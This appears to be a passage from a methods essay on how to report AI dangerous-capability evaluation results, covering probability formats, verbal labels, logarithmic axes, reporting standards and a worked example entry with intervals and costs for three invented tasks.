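A report can present Task B's success rate as 4%, "1 in 25", odds of 1 to 24, "unlikely", or a dot on a logarithmic axis. Experiments show that people draw different conclusions from these formats. Almost all the evidence comes from medicine and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the readers were mostly patients, students or members of the public. Officials who read AI evaluations may be more used to numbers, so the effects could be smaller for them.

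### Percentages, frequencies and odds

In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) asked 700 people in the UK to rate five risks of dying from COVID-19, between 0.1% and 20%, on a slider with no numbers. Some saw percentages and others saw frequencies out of 1,000. When people saw only the number, those shown 50 in 1,000 rated the risk higher than those shown 5%. This difference mostly disappeared when people also read a description of the patient.

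The description had a much larger effect than the format. On average, people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with two illnesses higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old. A task's name might influence readers of an AI evaluation in the same way, so that 0.1% beside "power-grid attack" looks worse than 20% beside "password recovery". Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to describe tasks plainly.

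Freeman and colleagues recommend stating risks mainly as percentages and adding a frequency out of 10,000 for balance, because percentages make a risk seem lower and frequencies make it seem higher. They note that most of these effects were small.

A frequency written as "1 in N" can also seem larger than the same probability written another way. In the seven experiments of *The 1-in-X Effect* (2011), people judged 1 in 200 to be bigger and more alarming than 5 in 1,000. Replications have been mixed. Three of the five replications in one series found no significant difference, but Savadori (2025) found the effect in a pilot with 176 people and in four experiments with 125 to 342 people each.

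*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how people read single health probabilities and rated most of the evidence as weak or insufficient. One of the better-supported findings is that people calculate more accurately with rates that share a denominator, so "4 in 100 and 10 in 100" is better than "1 in 25 and 1 in 10". A large study in the review found that people remember a percentage less well with each added decimal place, up to three, so task B's upper limit is better written as "14%" than as "13.71%". Part 2 lists the "1 in N" format among the choices that change how likely an event seems.

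A percentage also needs a reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify 10% of what. "A 4% chance on task B" has the same problem, and "4% of attempts at task B" fixes it.

Odds are harder to read but easier to calculate with. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) asked 329 medical and psychology students in Germany how likely a person with a positive test was to be infected. Each student solved the problem in both formats, and 36% answered correctly with frequencies, compared with 22% with odds. After two positive tests in a row, 11% answered correctly with odds and 5% with frequencies. Updating odds takes only one multiplication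 per test. In this problem, each positive result multiplied the odds by 8, from 10:990 to 80:990 and then to 640:990.

The most common mistake with odds on the single-test problem was getting the second number wrong. This does little harm for rare events, since odds of 1 to 24 and a chance of 1 in 24 are nearly the same. But someone who reads odds of 1 to 1 as "1 in 1" turns a 50% chance into a certainty. (The paper itself summarises the single-test result as an odds ratio of 2.41, although the share of correct answers differed by a factor of only 1.7.)

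### Verbal labels

Words such as "unlikely" tend to make small risks look larger. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written information about medicines' side effects and found that readers overestimated risks described in words. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people also gave higher estimates for words alone than for words with numbers, especially when the probability was low.

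Overestimation makes risks harder to tell apart, which is a problem even if it seems like a safe error for dangerous capabilities. If "very unlikely" covers both 0.04% and 4%, a reader can't see a hundredfold increase from one to the other. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested an official-style scheme that gives each phrase a numerical range. Among 1,202 participants, numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone and helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

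People may also read an evaluation through an AI summary. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people and ten language models to put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty. Seven of the models gave answers similar to people's, but prior knowledge of a statement affected the models' answers much more than people's. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines about two findings that scientists called "probable", it wrote a confident one about human-caused climate change and a weaker one about vaccines causing autism. Newer models may do better, but a number still leaves less room for this kind of reinterpretation than "unlikely" does.

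### Logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis can show 0.01% and 10% on one plot, but readers often misunderstand it. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see COVID-19 deaths on a linear or a logarithmic axis, then asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

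Readers have to calculate these percentages from the paper's regression table, which gives the results in log-odds. For the first question, the table shows −0.378 for the logarithmic group and an increase of 2.021 for the linear group. *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19*, the researchers' summary for general readers, uses percentages. It also reports that people in the logarithmic group predicted an average of 71,250 deaths a week later, while those in the linear group predicted 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

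The test question favours linear axes because it is about the absolute increase, which a linear axis shows directly. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic axes helped people predict how an exponential curve would continue. The effect of the axis on opinions is also uncertain. Romano and colleagues found differences in some policy preferences, while *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) found none in support for confinement.

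An evaluator can choose the axis based on what readers need to learn from the plot. A linear axis shows how many more successes to expect from a more capable model. A logarithmic axis shows by what factor a small probability has changed. Its labels should be ordinary percentages, with a note that each mark is ten times the last.

### What current reports let a reader recover

Readers who know the number of successes and attempts can convert the result to any of the scales in the earlier sections and calculate any of the intervals. AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives 3 successes in 10 attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens, so readers can see how little data there is and which budget the result applies to.

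AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, success in "every completed run", is less informative without a count. Constantin reported 12 runs, which puts the lower 95% bound on the success rate at about 78%. With three runs, the bound would have been only 37%. The word "completed" also leaves unclear how many runs did not finish and why. If two runs had stopped because the model got stuck, the success rate would be 12 in 14.

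Irregular reports costs as well as success rates, which few evaluators do. But a rate alone, such as the 4.16% for its network challenge, could come from about 1 success in 24 runs or 10 in 240. The Wilson interval would be 0.7% to 20% with 24 runs and 2.3% to 7.5% with 240, so the expected cost per success would be much less certain with 24.

Of these examples, the randomised trial of laboratory novices gives the most complete results, because readers can use its counts to calculate any measure it leaves out.

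Developers' own model reports can be harder to interpret because the test conditions change. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI tested o3 on a published benchmark of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test more realistic, but the scores were no longer comparable with published ones. In another OpenAI report, a model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, so readers can't assume that testing a model without safeguards shows its full ability.

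Public reporting of benchmark results in general has large gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a sampling setting. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. If that threshold means five percentage points, scores of 1% and 4% would count as agreement, although one is four times the other.

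### What the reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts, and they say it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. To earn minimum credit for its results, a report must give a suitable summary statistic with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs and a reason for choosing that statistic. STREAM lets the evaluator choose the statistic, and its checklist doesn't address scale.

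An evaluator could therefore report task B's faulty Wald interval, −1.4% to 9.4%, and still include every item that STREAM asks for. STREAM also suggests reporting the maximum score, because one dangerous answer can matter more than the average. This works for a test with many questions, but on a single task scored as success or failure, the maximum is 100% after the first success. For such a task, the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts is more useful to report.

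A correctly labelled interval can still be ambiguous. In one of STREAM's sample texts, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing the standard deviation of 8.2 points by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives almost the same margin, so the interval seems to cover only variation between runs. The best run scored 68.8%, seven more correct answers than average, so the test has about 32 questions. If those questions are meant to represent a wider set, the margin could be as large as 17 points either side, rather than 5.

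STREAM also requires reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would show that their conclusions are wrong. If evaluators settle these points before testing, they can't choose a scale or a prior to put the result on the convenient side of the threshold.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention which scale to use. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices in July. The document excludes the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents.

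Evaluation Cards come closest to recording the scale. They replace a bare score with a path that ends in a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. A reader can then tell a success rate for single attempts from a rate for at least one success in ten. But the path doesn't distinguish a raw success rate from one that a regression has pulled towards the rates on other tasks. Any of these standards could fix this with one extra line for the interval method, the fitting scale and the prior.

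### Does a single probability claim too much?

A more basic objection is that a probability can look precise when hardly any evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes this argument about forecasts of AI catastrophes. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts at 25%.

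In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against a star, which is 2/6, so it is 4/6. Based on the sides you have seen, a reasonable probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

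An expert's view then has three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. The values 0.25, 0.75 and 0 give a probability of 25%. So do 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, although an expert with those values knows almost nothing. If that expert's 0.001 became 0.002, the probability would rise to about 40%. Lohn is right that a policymaker should want to know which of these experts gave the estimate.

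The proposed solution has its own problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that there will be a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't, while another is 20% and 80% certain. One standard rule for combining their views gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2% each. Another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. There is also little evidence on how readers would understand such numbers. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, by Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, reviewed 413 experiments and found few on the deep uncertainty that concerns Lohn.

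Lohn's brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of an outcome, and also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

For a single task, evaluators can already separate randomness from ignorance by repeating the attempt and putting an interval around the success rate. They can also show how much the result depends on the prior by using several priors. For task A, the chance that p exceeds 1% ranges from 4% to 60% depending on the prior, which shows how little can be concluded from the data. Ignorance about whether the task resembles a real attack is harder to quantify, so the report should describe it in words.

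Decision-makers still need a number or a bound to act on. Suppose preparing for a star costs $3 and being unprepared for one costs $10, so preparation is worthwhile if the chance of a star is above 30%. Preparation is worthwhile at the Plausibility of 67% but not at the Belief of 17%, so someone has to choose which number to use. A bound or an interval is enough when both ends lead to the same decision. With a 10% threshold, this is true for task C but not for task B, where the decision depends on the burden of proof.

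### A model entry

The entry below reports the invented evaluation in full. The details of the conditions and scoring are also invented, and each attempt costs $20.

| Task | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Expected cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% | over $340 (one-sided 95% bound) |
| B | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% | $500 ($150 to $4,100) |
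| C | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.3% to 99.5% | $21 ($20 to $23) |

Success probability per attempt, tasks A and B (each mark is ten times the last):

```
        0.01%     0.1%      1%        10%       100%
        |---------|---------|---------|---------|
Task A  <---------------------------]
Task B                   [--------o----]
```

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Checkpoint of 3 November 2026, with cyber safeguards off |
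| Conditions | Command line and web browser; one prompt, fixed before the first attempt; limit of 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | 50 per task, with no exclusions |
| Scoring | Automatic check for a file on the target server; two people read the transcripts of all 50 successes and found no errors |
| Intervals | Two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, covering only the limited number of attempts |
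| Fitting scale and prior | Separate analysis of each task on the probability scale, with no regression or pooling; chance that p exceeds 10% on task B: 6.5% with the Jeffreys prior, 10% with a flat prior on p |
| Total cost | $3,000 |
| In words | Under these conditions, the model succeeds at task C in almost every attempt and at task B occasionally, and 50 failures at task A don't rule out success in up to about 7 attempts in 100. |

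The plot leaves out task C because the logarithmic axis would squeeze its whole interval into the width of about one character. Task A has an arrow instead of a dot because a logarithmic axis has no zero, and a dot at 0.01% would look like a measurement. The arrow shows that the data put no lower limit on the success probability.

If the percentages came from a hierarchical model, the entry would also need the link function, the priors for the average and spread of the tasks, and the unpooled intervals. The counts should stay in the table either way, so that a reader who disagrees with the priors can redo the analysis.

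### Three misleading versions

Suppose a report gives only this line: "Task B: 4.0% (95% CI 0% to 9.4%), below the 10% threshold." This is the Wald interval again, with the negative part cut off. The lower end can't be right, because a model with a success probability of zero could not have succeeded twice. The interval was also symmetric around 4% before it was cut, which is another warning sign for a rate this close to zero. An exact interval extends to 13.7%, so the result doesn't establish that the success probability is below 10%.

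Another version might read: "We estimate the model's success probability on task A at 0.1%." An evaluator can get this figure from the 50 failures by using a flat prior on log-odds between −20 and 20. Readers can check such an estimate by comparing it with 1 divided by the number of attempts, which is 2% here. An estimate 20 times smaller must come mainly from a prior, from other tasks, or from an indirect method. The report should state the source and give the upper bound from the attempts alone.

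The third version is a bar chart with a logarithmic axis. If the axis starts at 0.1%, task B's bar is a little over half as tall as task C's, although the model succeeds 24 times as often at task C. If the axis starts at 0.001%, task B's bar is almost three-quarters as tall. Readers compare the lengths of bars, but on a logarithmic axis those lengths depend on where the designer starts the axis. A bar chart whose axis has no zero is a warning sign. Dots with intervals would avoid the problem, because readers judge them by position against the labels.
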